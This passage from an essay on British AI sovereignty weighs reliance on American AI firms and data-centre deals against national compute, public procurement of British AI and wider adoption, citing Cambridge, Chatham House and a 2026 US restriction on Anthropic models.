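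A wider agreement with Washington, the Tech Prosperity Deal, prioritised data centres in the growth zones. Just Security argued that it would leave Britain more beholden to American companies, and called this a premature but still reversible sacrifice of sovereignty. Tech Policy Press' *Britain Doesn’t Need a 1 Trillion Company* said the deal made Britain "useful, not independent" and called for £10 billion of public money for computing that researchers, firms and government could use on national terms.

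*Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge University's AI programme, ai@cam, judged that the government's approach could "not yet" give Britain enough influence over the systems it uses, because it combined spending on infrastructure and research with deeper dependence on foreign AI. The programme's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* explains how public purchasing can make this dependence worse. Hospitals and councils that want to be more efficient tend to buy from established technology companies. British AI firms then lack the large, reliable customers they need to earn revenue and prove that their products work. If this is right, Clifford's plans for adoption could undermine his plans for national champions, unless officials change how they buy.

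Defenders reply that Britain will gain much more from using AI widely than from owning the best model. In *Time to Reset*, a talk at the FT's London headquarters, Lawrence (2026) said that the main benefit of AI would come from "millions of firms and workers building on top of it". He thought a country with a frontier lab that could not spread the technology would capture almost none of the value. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, similarly said in March 2026 that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy.

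Clifford has put increasing weight on adoption too. He warned that the engines of Britain's economy could face a "long, slow death" if the country adopted AI more slowly than its competitors (Prescott and Saunders, 2025, *Britain 'complacent' on AI take-up*). His plan included an estimate that adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. That figure came from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain, so it is best read as optimistic.

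Lawrence is persuasive about where the profits from AI are likely to be, but assumes that British firms can go on using foreign models. That assumption failed for a time when the US restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Tumbridge and Peake recount in *What is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use* that the order applied only to foreign nationals, but that Anthropic said it would "abruptly disable" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. More data centres in Britain would not have helped, because the order covered the models, not the computers. The more widely British firms and hospitals use a few American models, the more such an order would harm them.

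Few people on either side want Britain to make everything itself. The House of Lords Library found in July 2026 that Britain had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty. Ministers had instead tried to develop national capabilities in areas such as AI while working with other countries. Chatham House suggests a modest target of enough computing capacity under British control to keep critical AI services running, with part of any surplus going to start-ups and universities. Those services would also need models that no foreign government could withdraw, such as open models that Britain had already downloaded.

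Turobov (2025) proposes requiring a rising share of the public sector's AI purchases to go to British firms. That would give these firms the customers that the Cambridge researchers say they lack. It could also leave hospitals and councils with worse or more expensive tools for several years, which would slow the adoption that Clifford and Lawrence want.
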